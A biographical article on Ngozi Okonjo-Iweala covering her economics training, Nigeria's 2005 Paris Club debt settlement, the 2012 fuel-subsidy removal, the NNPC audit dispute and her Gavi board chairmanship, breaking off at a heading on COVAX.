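# Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala: from Nigerian finance minister to WTO Director-General

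## Economics training, the World Bank and Nigeria's debt deal, 1973–2006

Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala (born 13 June 1954) is a Nigerian economist and the Director-General of the World Trade Organization (WTO), a Geneva-based body with 166 members that negotiates and administers trade rules. She took office on 1 March 2021 and is the first woman and the first African to hold the post. Earlier she spent 25 years, in two periods, at the World Bank, the Washington-based lender to developing countries. She was Nigeria's finance minister from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2011 to 2015, and later chaired the board of Gavi, a public-private partnership that finances vaccines for lower-income countries. She became known as a negotiator in October 2005, when she led the Nigerian delegation that settled about $30 billion of debt to foreign governments.

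### Harvard, MIT and the World Bank

Okonjo-Iweala moved to the United States in 1973 and earned an economics degree from Harvard in 1976. She then earned a master's degree in city planning (1978) and a doctorate (1981) from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and wrote both theses on rural credit in Nigeria.

Okonjo-Iweala's master's thesis, *Indigenous Rural Savings and Credit Systems* (Okonjo, 1978), tested a belief then common among development economists that villagers in poor countries save too little to finance one another and so need credit from outside. She spent eight weeks interviewing people in Ogwashi-Uku, the farming town of about 20,000 where she was born. She found that they had considerable cash savings and a well-organised credit market of their own, which included *esusu*, associations whose members pay into a common pot and take turns drawing from it. Villages held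 land in common, so borrowers could not pledge it as collateral. Lenders instead asked for a trusted, well-to-do guarantor. She argued that governments should draw on these savings by combining the local associations with formal tools such as interest rate policy. Because the study covered only one town, she presented it as a preliminary case study. Her doctoral thesis, *Credit policy, rural financial markets, and Nigeria's agricultural development* (Okonjo-Iweala, 1981), also dealt with rural finance but included national credit policy.

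Okonjo-Iweala joined the World Bank in 1982 and stayed for 21 years, ending as vice-president and corporate secretary, the officer who handles the board's business. In 2000 President Olusegun Obasanjo brought her back to Nigeria for a short assignment to sort out the country's debt records and set up a Debt Management Office. Until then three departments had tracked the foreign debt without coordinating, and the government could not ask for relief on sums it had never reconciled with its creditors.

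### The economy she took over

After winning a second term in 2003, Obasanjo persuaded the World Bank's president, James Wolfensohn, to release Okonjo-Iweala, and she became finance minister that July. Oil brought in more than 95 per cent of export earnings, according to MercatorNet's *Another side to African debt relief*, and public spending rose and fell with it. Okonjo-Iweala and Osafo-Kwaako (2007) document these swings in *Nigeria's Economic Reforms*, a Brookings Institution paper published after she left office. In 2000 government revenue was 45 per cent of GDP and spending was less than 39 per cent. A year later spending rose to 50 per cent. In 2002 revenue fell by ten percentage points of GDP, and the government could not cut spending fast enough to avoid a deficit.

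Budgets of this kind left half-built projects and unpaid bills, including about $1.17 billion owed to domestic contractors by 2003. Private firms put their money into short-term trading and avoided long-term investments. Between 1992 and 2002 the economy grew by about 2.25 per cent a year while the population grew by 2.8 per cent, so the average Nigerian became poorer. Inflation averaged almost 29 per cent. The ministry was badly equipped to respond. About 70 per cent of its workers were clerks, cleaners and other low-level staff, and only 8 per cent had degrees related to economics, finance or accounting.

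Nigeria began to borrow abroad on a large scale in 1978, under Obasanjo's earlier military government. It went on borrowing after the oil price fell in 1982, using new loans to pay old ones. When the price fell again in 1985, it could no longer pay. Commercial banks agreed to reduce its debt steeply in 1992, but the Paris Club, a group of creditor governments that negotiates jointly with countries that cannot repay them, did not. Dijkstra (2013), in *What did 18 billion dollars achieve?*, says this was because Nigeria had failed to comply with its 1991 programme with the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and because the World Bank did not class it as "IDA-only", the status of countries poor enough to borrow solely from the Bank's concessional arm.

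From 1993 Nigeria limited its debt payments to 30 per cent of oil revenue and paid the banks and multilateral lenders first. Arrears to the Paris Club mounted, and the debt to its members grew from $16.4 billion in 1992 to $30.8 billion in 2004, according to Rieffel (2005). Less than a quarter of the debt was in dollars, so its dollar value rose when the dollar fell. Okonjo-Iweala, quoted by the Nairametrics columnist Kalu Aja, estimated that this had added over $5 billion since 2001. A rescheduling in December 2000 eased the payments for a while but did not reduce the total debt.

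### The oil-price rule and the published accounts

Her team responded to the swings mainly with the oil-price fiscal rule. Each year the government based its budget on a cautious oil price and an estimate of output. Oil revenue above the budgeted amount went into the Excess Crude Account at the central bank.

Suppose the government expects to sell 100 million barrels (an illustrative figure) and budgets at $30 a barrel, the price it assumed for 2005. It plans to spend $3 billion of oil money. Oil actually averaged $54.20 that year, so sales bring in $5.42 billion, and the extra $2.42 billion goes into the account. If the price then drops to $28, a government still budgeting at $30 is short by $0.2 billion and can cover the gap from its savings. If it had let spending rise to match oil income at $54.20, it would be short by $2.62 billion.

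The government had to judge how cautious its assumed oil price should be. It chose $25 a barrel for 2004, $30 for 2005 and $35 for 2006, so planned spending still rose, but more slowly than the market price, which Okonjo-Iweala and Osafo-Kwaako put at about $68 in 2006. Under the constitution, the savings belonged to all three tiers of government (federal, state and local), so 36 state governors had an interest in spending them. A Fiscal Responsibility Bill to give the reforms a legal basis was still before parliament in 2006.

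The second, simpler measure began in January 2004, when the finance ministry started publishing the monthly revenue shares of the federal government, each state, the capital territory and all 774 local governments. States and local governments received about half of all government revenue, but the public had previously had little means of knowing how much went to each. Anyone could now compare what a governor had received with what he had built. The figures did not show how the money was spent, though, and Okonjo-Iweala and Osafo-Kwaako list extending reform to the states among the unfinished tasks.

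The economic team also cut about 35,700 posts from the civil service and removed an estimated 8,000 "ghost workers", people who existed only on the payroll. Charles Soludo, the central bank governor, forced banks to raise more capital, and their number fell from 89 to 25. Okonjo-Iweala described these years in her book *Reforming the Unreformable* (2012).

### What the reforms achieved

The 2007 paper is her account of her own work, and it reports good results. The budget went from a deficit of 3.5 per cent of GDP in 2003 to surpluses of about 10 per cent in 2004 and 11 per cent in 2005. The Excess Crude Account held $17.68 billion at the end of 2005. By July 2006 foreign reserves had reached some $38 billion, about five times their level at the end of 2003. Inflation fell from 21.8 to 11.6 per cent in two years, and growth averaged 7.1 per cent a year from 2003 to 2006.

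The IMF (2005) agreed with her that all three tiers of government had kept to the rule since early 2004 and that large surpluses had followed. Its estimate of the 2004 surplus was lower, at 7.7 per cent of GDP, and it was more critical of 2005. Twelve-month inflation reached 26 per cent that July, which the Fund attributed to expansionary policy and higher food prices. The central bank had also been slow to absorb the extra money in circulation. Although the rule held back part of the windfall, government spending was still rising considerably, and the deficit excluding oil income was set to widen by 5 per cent of non-oil GDP.

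The paper's average growth figure needs qualifying because it includes 10.9 per cent for 2003, when oil output rose by 26.5 per cent and she was in office for less than half the year. Without 2003, the average falls to 5.8 per cent. Growth outside the oil sector is better evidence for her case. It rose from 4.4 per cent in 2003 to 8.2 per cent in 2005, although the same table puts it at 8 per cent in 2002, before the reforms began.

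Dijkstra, who led an independent evaluation of the debt deal for the Dutch and Belgian governments, thinks that the reforms were real and that the hope of debt relief drove them. It gave politicians a reason to accept measures they had resisted for years. Of the 15 people her team asked, 11, including all the key government figures, said that the prospect of relief had given the reforms moderate or strong leverage. Their answers call for some caution because they were looking back after five years on something they had helped bring about, but their account fits the order of events. Britain and the United States had told Nigeria from the start that reform had to come before any debt reduction.

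### The Paris Club deal

The Paris Club required Nigeria to have a formal IMF programme before it would negotiate. Many Nigerians opposed another one, and with reserves rising, the country did not need an IMF loan. The solution was the Policy Support Instrument, which the IMF was then designing. It was a two-year programme with targets and half-yearly reviews, held to the same standard as a regular IMF loan programme, but it provided no money. Nigeria became the first country to use it. Most of the content came from the government's own reform strategy. The finance ministry wanted to include all of its planned reforms as benchmarks, but the IMF preferred a shorter list, according to the Dutch–Belgian evaluation, IOB's *Mutual interests* (2011).

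The IMF's board approved the programme on 17 October 2005. Talks opened in Paris the next day and ended on 20 October. The Paris Club's *Nigeria Debt treatment* (2005) puts the debt covered at $30.066 billion, owed to 15 countries, and divides the settlement into two phases.

In the first phase, Nigeria paid its arrears, plus a sum called "levelling up" for creditors it had previously paid less than others. The creditors then cancelled 33 per cent of the eligible debt, which consisted of loans made before the cut-off date of 1 October 1985. The second phase could begin only once the IMF's board had approved its first review of the programme. Nigeria then had to repay its post-cut-off loans in full. The creditors cancelled a further 34 per cent of the eligible debt, and Nigeria bought back the rest at a discount. The two cancellations add up to 67 per cent, the Club's standard reduction for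 poor countries under its Naples terms.

IOB's rounded figures show how the sums fit together:

| Step | Nigeria pays ($bn) | Creditors cancel ($bn) | Debt left ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting debt | | | 30.4 |
| Arrears and levelling up | 6.3 | | 24.1 |
| First cancellation (33%) | | 8.0 | 16.1 |
| Post-cut-off loans and price of the buyback | 6.1 | | 10.0 |
| Second cancellation (34%) | | 8.0 | 2.0 |
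| Discount on the buyback | | 2.0 | 0 |
| Total | 12.4 | 18.0 | |

The total is slightly above the official $30.066 billion, probably because the $18 billion relief estimate included interest on deferred payments, as the Paris Club (2005) stated.

Sources differ on the size of the buyback discount. The Club's announcement refers only to a "market-related discount". Devex (2005) reported 25 per cent, and Okonjo-Iweala's own paper gives the same figure, with $8 billion of debt bought for $6 billion. IOB's evaluators heard about 35 per cent from people involved in the deal and got the same result when they reconstructed the Belgian and Dutch accounts. Both figures can be right, because Nigeria's second payment covered the post-cut-off loans, at full price, as well as the buyback. The $2 billion saving is 25 per cent of the whole $8 billion but a larger share of the debt bought at a discount.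 About 35 per cent is therefore the better estimate for the buyback alone, though the exact sums remain unpublished.

The money for the debt deal came from the Excess Crude Account. Because the states partly owned the account, every state assembly had to approve the payment by resolution, and the federal government negotiated a scheme under which states with large debts compensated those with small ones. The IMF (2006) completed the decisive first review on 17 April 2006, and Nigeria finished the transaction that month. Exchange-rate movements had reduced its payments to $12.1 billion.

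### Her part, the oil price and the creditors' politics

Nigerians still dispute who deserves credit for the debt deal. In August 2026 Donald Duke, a former state governor who took part in the early debt campaign, said the achievement was Obasanjo's and that Okonjo-Iweala had merely run errands. Jide Akintunde responded in Financial Nigeria's *Nigeria's Paris Club debt deal* (2026), a fiercely partisan piece with a useful chronology. Obasanjo's personal campaign in his first term had produced only the rescheduling of 2000. Creditors agreed to reduce the debt after the reforms, and Okonjo-Iweala headed the delegation that concluded the agreement.

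According to IOB, the finance ministers of the G8 group of large industrial powers settled on debt cancellation of roughly 60 per cent in London in June 2005. Nigeria had hoped for 70 per cent and regarded 67 as its minimum. Gordon Brown, the British finance minister, checked the 60 per cent figure with Okonjo-Iweala, and she checked it with Obasanjo. A US diplomatic cable from that summer, published by Scoop, also gives that figure. Akintunde therefore goes too far in saying that on the eve of the Paris meeting nobody had agreed how much debt the creditors would cancel. The phasing, the terms of the buyback and the fit with Paris Club rules were still to be settled in October.

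The smaller creditors nearly stopped the deal. Austria, Denmark, the Netherlands and Switzerland resented that it had been negotiated without them, doubted that an oil exporter needed relief when oil prices were so high, and suggested cancelling 30 or 50 per cent of the debt. They agreed after visits from Obasanjo and senior officials. In return, they secured the formal IMF programme and had the second phase of the deal tied to the programme's first review.

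Early in 2005 the IMF judged that Nigeria's debt would remain sustainable even if the oil price dropped by a normal margin, and would become unsustainable only if the price fell a further $6 a barrel. A World Bank study found the debt unsustainable because it included what Nigeria would have to spend to meet the Millennium Development Goals, the United Nations' poverty targets for 2015. Dijkstra concludes that Nigeria could have paid and that politics on both sides produced the deal. Britain was chairing the G8 and wanted a success on African debt. The United States worried that Nigeria, an oil supplier, could become a failed state. Creditors could report the cancelled sums as development aid without providing new money, although nearly 98 per cent of the debt came from commercial lending, mostly export credits.

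High oil prices weakened Nigeria's claim that it was too poor to pay, but they also supplied the cash that made the creditors willing to settle. Todd Moss of the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, proposed the buyback in April 2005, and the think tank had also argued for moving Nigeria into the IDA-only class. Okonjo-Iweala acknowledged both contributions in a tribute in the center's *Nigerian Debt Relief*. She led the economic team that built the record the creditors had demanded, negotiated an interim payment of $1 billion a year to the Paris Club, and made sure Nigeria paid it in 2004. She also lobbied in London and Washington while Obasanjo lobbied heads of government. These efforts would hardly have been enough without the oil boom and the British chairmanship, but the boom alone would have given the creditors a reason to ask for full payment.

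### Should a poor country have paid $12 billion?

Campaigners objected to the price of the deal. Pambazuka's *Nigeria* (2005) warned in August, before the deal was final, that Nigeria might send more money to rich countries in the short term. Social Watch's *Costly "debt relief" and trade agreements* (2006) pointed out that the government had paid over $12 billion within seven months in a country where 70 per cent of people lived on less than a dollar a day.

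Okonjo-Iweala replied that a 60 per cent write-off compared well with the $40 billion that creditors were cancelling for 18 heavily indebted poor countries, as GlobalCapital's *Paris Club members grant USD 18bn debt pardon to Nigeria* reported. That is true in dollars, but Nigeria's terms were harsher. It had to pay the other 40 per cent up front, which the 18 countries did not, and they usually had a larger share of their debt forgiven. Her stronger argument, in the 2007 paper, is that debt service had been crowding out social spending and that the deal freed about $1 billion a year. The federal share, some $750 million in 2006, went to health, schools, water, rural electricity and similar programmes, and was tracked through a system called the Virtual Poverty Fund. Officials and others close to the fund told Dijkstra's team that most of this was additional spending, though some of it replaced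 existing spending in the big ministries.

The campaigners were right about the deal's effect on cash flow, which lasted longer than they claimed. Dijkstra assumes that without a deal Nigeria would have kept paying about $1 billion of the $3 billion due each year. On that basis, it took twelve years, until around 2019, to recover its $12 billion. On the same assumption, its debt would have reached $54 billion by 2009, compared with the actual figure of $4 billion. The $50 billion difference somewhat overstates the deal's benefit, because Nigeria would not have been paying most of that debt anyway. The unpaid debt would still have hurt its creditworthiness, however, and in 2006 the country obtained its first sovereign rating, BB−.

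The payment also came from savings, not from that year's budget for clinics or schools. Total reserves stood at $29 billion in November 2005, and spending another $12 billion at home all at once would have been risky a few months after inflation had reached 26 per cent. Dijkstra adds that much of the money would never have been saved without the prospect of relief. If she is right, Nigeria had less of a choice between paying creditors and building schools with the same $12 billion than the critics supposed. Their case is stronger over a longer period, because a government that had saved the money for other reasons could have spent it gradually on roads and power.

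### The foreign ministry and resignation

On 21 June 2006, two months after Nigeria cleared the debt, Obasanjo moved Okonjo-Iweala from the finance ministry to the foreign ministry. She was the first woman to lead either ministry. She resigned in August.

Accounts differ on why Obasanjo moved her from the finance ministry. Dijkstra connects the move with his attempt to change the constitution and win a third term. In this account, he needed political support, fiscal discipline slackened, and her position at finance became "untenable". Duke has called the move a dismissal. Akintunde disputes that, citing a Reuters report from the time that Obasanjo kept her as head of the economic team and left her in charge of relations with international lenders. When she resigned, Obasanjo credited her World Bank experience and contacts with helping to win debt relief that had "eluded us for so long". Such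 praise is routine for a departing minister and does not rule out Dijkstra's explanation.

Her programme continued for a time under her successor, Nenadi Usman. At its second review, the IMF noted that inflation had been in single digits since mid-2006. But before the 2007 elections, the government missed many of the programme's targets and applied the oil-price rule less strictly. The oil savings shrank in later years.

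## World Bank managing director and finance minister again, 2007–2015

Okonjo-Iweala returned to the World Bank in December 2007 as a managing director, a rank just below the president. She oversaw an $81 billion portfolio in Africa, South Asia, Europe and Central Asia. She led several of the Bank's programmes to help low-income countries through the steep rise in food prices, which had already begun, and the global financial crisis that followed. In 2010 she chaired the round that raised $49.3 billion for the International Development Association (IDA), the Bank's concessional arm, which donor governments have to refill every few years.

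In 2012, by then back in the Nigerian government, she stood for president of the Bank. Every president had been an American, because by convention the United States, the largest shareholder, chose the winner. New rules were supposed to make the contest open. She and José Antonio Ocampo, a former Colombian finance minister, lost to the American nominee, Jim Yong Kim, the president of Dartmouth College. At a London conference covered by Fortune (2014), she said it had saddened her that "people would write one thing in the rules and actually do the opposite". The old convention would have produced the same result, though the Bank's directors may have preferred Kim on merit.

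### The fuel subsidy

President Goodluck Jonathan made her finance minister in August 2011 and gave her a new second title, coordinating minister for the economy. Her first big conflict was over petrol. Nigeria exported crude oil but refined too little of it, so it had to import fuel. The government fixed the pump price and paid fuel marketers the difference between that price and the market rate, as CSEA, an Abuja think tank she founded, explains.

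By the end of 2011, a litre of petrol cost 139 naira to land in Nigeria and sold for 65, according to African Liberty. Covering the difference cost the government about 1,200 billion naira ($7.6 billion) a year, or 2.6 per cent of GDP. Subsidy payments in 2011 equalled 19 per cent of the federal budget. The bill also rose with the oil price, so it reduced the windfall that the oil-price rule was supposed to save.

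The subsidy's critics argued that it was expensive and that most of the money went to richer people, who use the most energy, according to IISD, a sustainable development institute. Some of the money also benefited consumers in Benin, where subsidised Nigerian petrol made up more than 80 per cent of petrol consumption, according to the IMF's *Nigeria 2013 Article IV Consultation* (2014). But many Nigerians saw cheap petrol as one of the few benefits they got from their country's oil. Although poor households received less of the subsidy, they spent most of their income on food and transport, so a sudden rise in fuel prices hurt them badly.

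The government ended the fuel subsidy on 1 January 2012, and the pump price rose overnight from 65 to 141 naira. Officials said this would save $8 billion a year, Duval Smith (2012) reported. The economist Jeffrey Sachs, in *Nigeria Hurtles Into a Tense Crossroad*, backed the reformers after meeting Jonathan and his economic team that week. The unions called a national strike, which lasted six days according to Euromoney, and protesters adopted the slogan "Remove corruption, not [the] subsidy". Security forces killed at least 11 protesters, according to currentaffairs.ng's *Occupy Nigeria*, but that page also gives the strike's length as two weeks, so its death toll needs confirmation.

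GlobalCapital's *Subsidy backlash highlights Nigeria policy bind* reported that the government retreated to a price of 97 naira after oil workers threatened to stop production. The new price closed a little over two-fifths of the gap between the old price and the landing cost of 139 naira, so part of the subsidy remained.

Global Risk Insights' *Nigeria's failed attempt at subsidy reform* faults the government for announcing a programme to cushion the blow only a month before raising prices, publishing no thorough study of the costs, and giving families no time to adjust their budgets. At a 2018 event described by Africa at LSE (2018), Okonjo-Iweala conceded that Jonathan's administration had communicated badly. A price rise did not have to lead to a strike. When a later government scrapped the subsidy in 2023, the main union federation called off its planned strike and no large protests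 followed (Kyle and Andam, 2023).

### The fraud inquiry and the kidnapping

The slogan about corruption had some basis. A House of Representatives inquiry in 2012 estimated that in 2011 the government had paid subsidies on 3.3 billion litres of petrol that never reached the Nigerian market. At 74 naira a litre, that comes to about 244 billion naira, or $1.5 billion, roughly a fifth of the annual bill. If this estimate, one of several, is about right, stopping the fraud would have saved a great deal of money but left most of the cost in place.

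Okonjo-Iweala's ministry began to challenge marketers' claims and, from 2012, to publish each subsidy payment. In December 2012 kidnappers seized her 83-year-old mother. They first demanded that Okonjo-Iweala resign on live television and leave the country, according to her publisher, Penguin (2020). Okonjo-Iweala stayed in office. After about a week her mother got free of her bonds, slid down an embankment to a road and flagged down a motorcycle taxi, according to Devex's *Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala memoir offers guide to fighting corruption*.

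In her memoir, *Fighting corruption is dangerous* (2018), she connects the abduction with the crackdown on subsidy claims. The kidnappers' demand supports this connection, since ordinary criminals would have asked for money. It is less certain who sent them, and a review in the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay refers only to the "suspected behest" of oil marketers. The book also describes pettier reprisals. After she stopped a duplicate cargo-tracking contract at the ports, she could no longer use the VIP entrances to the president's residence and had to take the visiting head of the IMF through the gardens.

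### Payroll, treasury and the size of the economy

Her less public work was on government payment systems. A central payroll system matched salaries to identified employees to keep out ghost workers, and a second system tracked spending electronically. The Treasury Single Account gathered public money that agencies had kept in many separate bank accounts, which let the treasury see its cash and made the money harder to divert. The IMF's 2014 report listed the account's wider coverage as notable progress, though the roll-out was still incomplete.

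According to the government, the payroll system had removed 62,893 ghost workers and saved $1.25 billion by February 2015. Okonjo-Iweala's team had estimated 8,000 ghost workers in her first term, almost eight times fewer. The reported savings come to nearly $20,000 per ghost worker, in a country where GDP per head was about $1,700 at the start of 2012. The total is plausible only if it covers several years of pay or includes other savings.

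In April 2014 the National Bureau of Statistics rebased Nigeria's GDP for the first time in 24 years. Statisticians estimate GDP by weighting each industry by its size in a base year. Nigeria's old weights predated mobile phones and the growth of Nollywood, its film industry, so the estimates missed much of what people were producing. Suppose the old method finds output worth 100, and a new survey finds another 80 that nobody had counted. Measured GDP rises to 180, but nobody has earned any more. A government debt of 20 falls from 20 to 11 per cent of GDP, although the amount owed is unchanged.

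The new figures almost doubled Nigeria's measured GDP and moved it past South Africa as Africa's largest economy. They also changed the economy's apparent make-up, with services accounting for more than half of output in 2013 and oil for only 13 per cent, according to the IMF (2015). Oil still brought in much of the government's revenue and most of the foreign exchange. Okonjo-Iweala's office argued that the exercise showed which industries to support and where to look for taxes outside oil. That is a fair reason to improve statistics, but the new ranking was no evidence that her policies had made the economy grow.

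### The YouWiN! grants

The best evidence on any policy of her second term concerns Youth Enterprise With Innovation in Nigeria (YouWiN!), a business plan competition that the finance ministry ran with two other ministries. McKenzie (2017) evaluated its first round in *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship*. Nigerians aged 40 or under sent in 23,844 applications. The organisers invited 6,000 applicants to a four-day course, scored the 4,510 plans submitted afterwards, and picked 2,400 semi-finalists. About 480 won outright on their scores or a panel's judgement.

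A lottery decided most of the other awards, partly to prevent political or ethnic favouritism. It also allowed McKenzie, a World Bank economist, to test the awards' effects fairly by comparing 729 randomly chosen winners with 1,112 semi-finalists who had lost the draw. Winners received an average of about $50,000 in four instalments, with the last two dependent on modest targets for sales and hiring.

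| | New businesses: without grant | Effect of winning | Existing businesses: without grant | Effect of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In business after 3 years | 54% | +37 points | 76% | +20 points |
| Ten or more workers after 3 years | 11% | +23 points | 17% | +21 points |
| Average workers after 3 years | 3.8 | +5.2 | 5.6 | +4.4 |
| In business in 2016 | 53% | +24 points | 76% | +10 points |
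| Average workers in 2016 | 3.8 | +2.6 | 5.2 | +3.0 |

The 2016 survey took place during a recession, and smaller gains remained. Owners supplied most of the data. Interviewers who counted staff on the premises saw fewer workers than the owners reported, but still found clearly more at the winners' firms.

McKenzie estimates that the first round created 7,027 jobs at a cost of $8,538 each. Other job programmes typically cost at least $11,000 per job, according to Quartz's *Giving poor people cash is a good idea*. About half of McKenzie's jobs estimate is based on the lottery. The rest is based on matching the outright winners with similar applicants, which is weaker evidence. Some winners may have taken customers from firms outside the study, although McKenzie found no sign that they had undercut rivals on price.

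The government claimed more jobs because it counted everyone on the winners' staff as a new job. Okonjo-Iweala's spokesman, Paul Nwabuikwu, wrote in 2015 that the first 2,400 winners had created about 22,000 jobs, or nine each. The lottery winners in McKenzie's study also employed about nine people each, but he calculates that almost half of those jobs would have existed without the grants.

The competition's effect seems to have come from the grants. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship*, the training course had no effect by itself, and semi-finalists with weaker plans did as well with the grants as those with better ones. The competition found people who could use capital, but its judges could not predict which of them would use it best.

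### Sanusi and the oil company's accounts

In September 2013 Lamido Sanusi, the central bank governor, wrote to Jonathan about the Nigerian National Petroleum Corporation (NNPC), the state oil company. He said that between January 2012 and July 2013 it had sold $65 billion of the government's crude and handed over only $15.2 billion, leaving $49.8 billion outstanding. He later reduced the figure to $20 billion, and a government committee put it at $10.8 billion. International Accounting Bulletin reported that Jonathan suspended Sanusi after he took the $20 billion claim to a Senate committee in February 2014. The government accused Sanusi of financial recklessness at the central bank.

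Okonjo-Iweala promised a forensic audit, and the government hired the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). Their final report, PwC's *Investigative Forensic Audit into the Allegations of Unremitted Funds into the Federation* (2015), started from NNPC's crude sales and subtracted the sums that the company said it had been entitled to keep:

| January 2012 to July 2013 | $bn |
|---|---|
| Revenue from crude oil | 69.34 |
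| Petrol and kerosene subsidy | −8.70 |
| Revenue kept by NPDC, NNPC's production subsidiary | −5.11 |
| Outside financing and direct costs | −2.65 |
| Salaries, operations and other payments | −2.81 |
| Amount due to the treasury | 50.07 |
| Amount actually paid | 50.81 |

By this calculation, NNPC had overpaid by $0.74 billion. But NPDC still owed $2.22 billion in taxes, royalties and payments for oil fields, so PwC concluded that the two companies should refund at least $1.48 billion. NNPC replied that this sum had never been part of the dispute, according to Realnews' *PricewaterhouseCoopers’ Audit Report Clears NNPC*.

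The result depends on which deductions the law allowed. NNPC claimed $2.81 billion for salaries and other costs only in January 2015, after PwC had submitted its first report. Without that deduction, the refund rises to $4.29 billion. The subsidy deduction includes $3.38 billion for kerosene, although a presidential directive had ordered an end to that subsidy in 2009 and the 2012 and 2013 budgets contained no money for it. Jonathan maintained that the subsidy was still in force. If it was not, also removing the kerosene deduction raises the refund to about $7.7 billion. That total excludes any part of NPDC's $5.11 billion that may have belonged to the treasury.

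Aaron Sayne and Alexandra Gillies of the Natural Resource Governance Institute (NRGI) called PwC's work a reconciliation of revenue rather than a forensic audit. PwC had relied on documents it could not authenticate and had interviewed nobody at NPDC. It warned that it had not followed auditing standards and could not vouch for its information.

Sanusi's original figure of $49.8 billion was certainly wrong, since PwC traced more than $50 billion into government accounts. But he was right about the underlying weakness, which was that NNPC decided for itself how much money to keep. It spent 46 per cent of its revenue from crude meant for the domestic market on operations and subsidies, and PwC wrote that the law seemed to give it a "blank" cheque. Okonjo-Iweala's ministry had to budget with whatever was left, and the government agencies that should have checked the figures relied on NNPC's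 own data.

### Soludo's "missing trillions"

Charles Soludo, the former central bank governor who had worked with her on the reforms of 2003–2006, attacked her record in January 2015, shortly before a presidential election. Nwabuikwu answered that Soludo had mismanaged the banks and left taxpayers with liabilities of 5.67 trillion naira. Soludo replied with a longer, angrier article, which Okelola (2015) reposted in full in *Soludo replies Okonjo-Iweala, accuses her of forging national economics statistics*.

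Its main claim was that more than 30 trillion naira had been stolen, lost, left unaccounted for or "simply mismanaged" in four years. Soludo counted $60 billion of stolen oil, a $60 billion shortfall in foreign reserves and Sanusi's $20 billion, which total 29.4 trillion naira at his rate of about 210 to the dollar. He also included items such as customs waivers but gave no figures for them.

Soludo's sum does not hold up. He counted some money twice, because less theft and fuller payments from NNPC would have raised reserves. For most of those four years the official exchange rate was around 155 naira to the dollar, which would cut the total to under 22 trillion naira. Jonathan replied that his government had never earned 30 trillion naira, according to Oriental News' *Jonathan replies Soludo over “missing N30 trillion” claim* (2015). This only partly answered Soludo, because stolen oil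 never becomes government revenue.

They also argued over the poverty rate. Soludo used the statistics bureau's 2011 figure of 71 per cent and accused her of asking the World Bank to help replace it. Nwabuikwu cited the Bank's estimate of 33.1 per cent for 2012/2013 and said the bureau had departed from the international method. The two figures differ largely because the sources defined and measured poverty differently, so comparing them reveals little about whether Nigerians had become poorer under Jonathan.

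### Who spent the oil savings?

Soludo had a stronger case when he asked why Nigeria had saved so little while oil sold for over $100 a barrel. The Excess Crude Account held about $21 billion in 2008, according to BusinessDay's *IMF staff conclude 2014 Article IV Mission to Nigeria*. It held $2 billion at the end of 2014, just after the oil price collapsed.

Okonjo-Iweala blamed the state governors. A finance ministry statement carried by TheCable said they had opposed building up the account, pressed for the money to be shared out, and taken the federal government to the Supreme Court. Soludo replied that governors had never agreed to saving, even under Obasanjo, who had saved anyway. He also asked why the federal government, which was running deficits, had not saved part of its own share. One governor, quoted by Nairametrics, said he and his colleagues had been willing to save but demanded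 their share because the president kept approving withdrawals that nobody explained to them.

Part of the fall came before her return. *When rainy day funds run dry* (Roy, Watkins and colleagues, 2022) found that the government drew on the account in the crisis of 2008–2009 and that withdrawals peaked in 2011, the year of Nigeria's highest oil revenue. The steepest documented drop in her second term was in 2013, when the account and the new sovereign wealth fund together shrank from $11 billion to $3 billion. The IMF attributed this largely to oil theft and lost production.

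Theft could drain the savings even at high prices because the budget assumed a quantity of oil as well as a price. Suppose the government plans to sell 100 million barrels at $80, for $8 billion. If theft and damaged pipelines leave it with only 75 million, it earns less than $7.9 billion even at $105 a barrel and has to draw on savings. Lost output was only part of the explanation. According to Nairametrics (2015), oil revenue fell from $45 billion in 2011 to $32.3 billion in 2014 while the volume sold fell by about 8 per cent, and the IMF found the drop larger than prices and production could explain.

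Even Soludo confirms the governors' resistance, which helps to explain why the account did not grow but does not excuse the federal government. Roy and colleagues list current spending, fuel subsidies, debt and power projects among the main uses of the money, all outside the account's purpose. They also blame parliament for altering the budgeted oil price and NNPC for holding back revenue. The law set no procedure for withdrawals, which left the savings open to everyone with a claim on them. Okonjo-Iweala had argued for saving, but the account she had helped to create in 2004 was nearly empty when Nigeria needed it.

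The quarrel continued after she left office on 29 May 2015, following Jonathan's election defeat. Nine days earlier, News Express' *Okonjo-Iweala dismisses governors’ request to account for $20 billion* (2015) reported that she had rejected the governors' demand as baseless. They then accused her of spending $2.1 billion from the account without authority. In a statement published by TheWill, she replied that state finance commissioners had discussed all such spending at their regular meetings with federal officials. According to a headline on the news site Okay.ng, the committee denied approving the withdrawal. In 2016 she spoke of a lack of political will to save when oil was expensive. Newspapers took this as criticism of Jonathan, but ThisDay's *I Did Not Indict Jonathan, Says Okonjo-Iweala* (2016) reported her spokesman's statement that she had meant the governors.

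## Gavi, the WTO selection and the first term, 2016–2024

In September 2015, less than four months after leaving the Nigerian government, Okonjo-Iweala became chair-elect of Gavi's board, and in January 2016 she became chair. Gavi raises money from governments and foundations, uses it to buy vaccines in bulk for lower-income countries, and expects those countries to pay a growing share as their incomes rise. About 19 million children a year were missing a full course of the most basic vaccines, according to Gavi (2015), and more than 20 countries were preparing to pay the full cost of their vaccine programmes by 2020. Gavi planned to help vaccinate another 300 million children and prevent five to six million deaths in 2016–2020, as Legit.ng's *Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala is re-appointed as chair of Gavi board* reported.

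The chair cannot run Gavi alone, because the board takes the main decisions together and appoints the chief executive. Donor and recipient governments, UN agencies, vaccine makers, the Gates Foundation and independent members sit on the board. Under Gavi's *Board and Board Committee Operating Procedures* (2020), the chair presides over meetings, helps prepare the agenda, and makes sure the board assesses the chief executive every year. In exceptional circumstances she can call a meeting at two working days' notice. She also heads the Market-Sensitive Decisions Committee, the only standing committee that can decide on the board's behalf.

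That committee came out of a review in Okonjo-Iweala's first year, which she wanted partly to assess how the board worked. Gavi's *Review of Committee Charters* (2017) lists complaints that members spent too much time reading out statements, that developing countries had less influence because of language and the volume of paperwork, and that the chief executive's reports contained "just too much good news". The board abolished its Executive Committee, created the new committee and introduced French interpretation at all its meetings, but was reluctant to let its other committees take decisions.

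### COVAX

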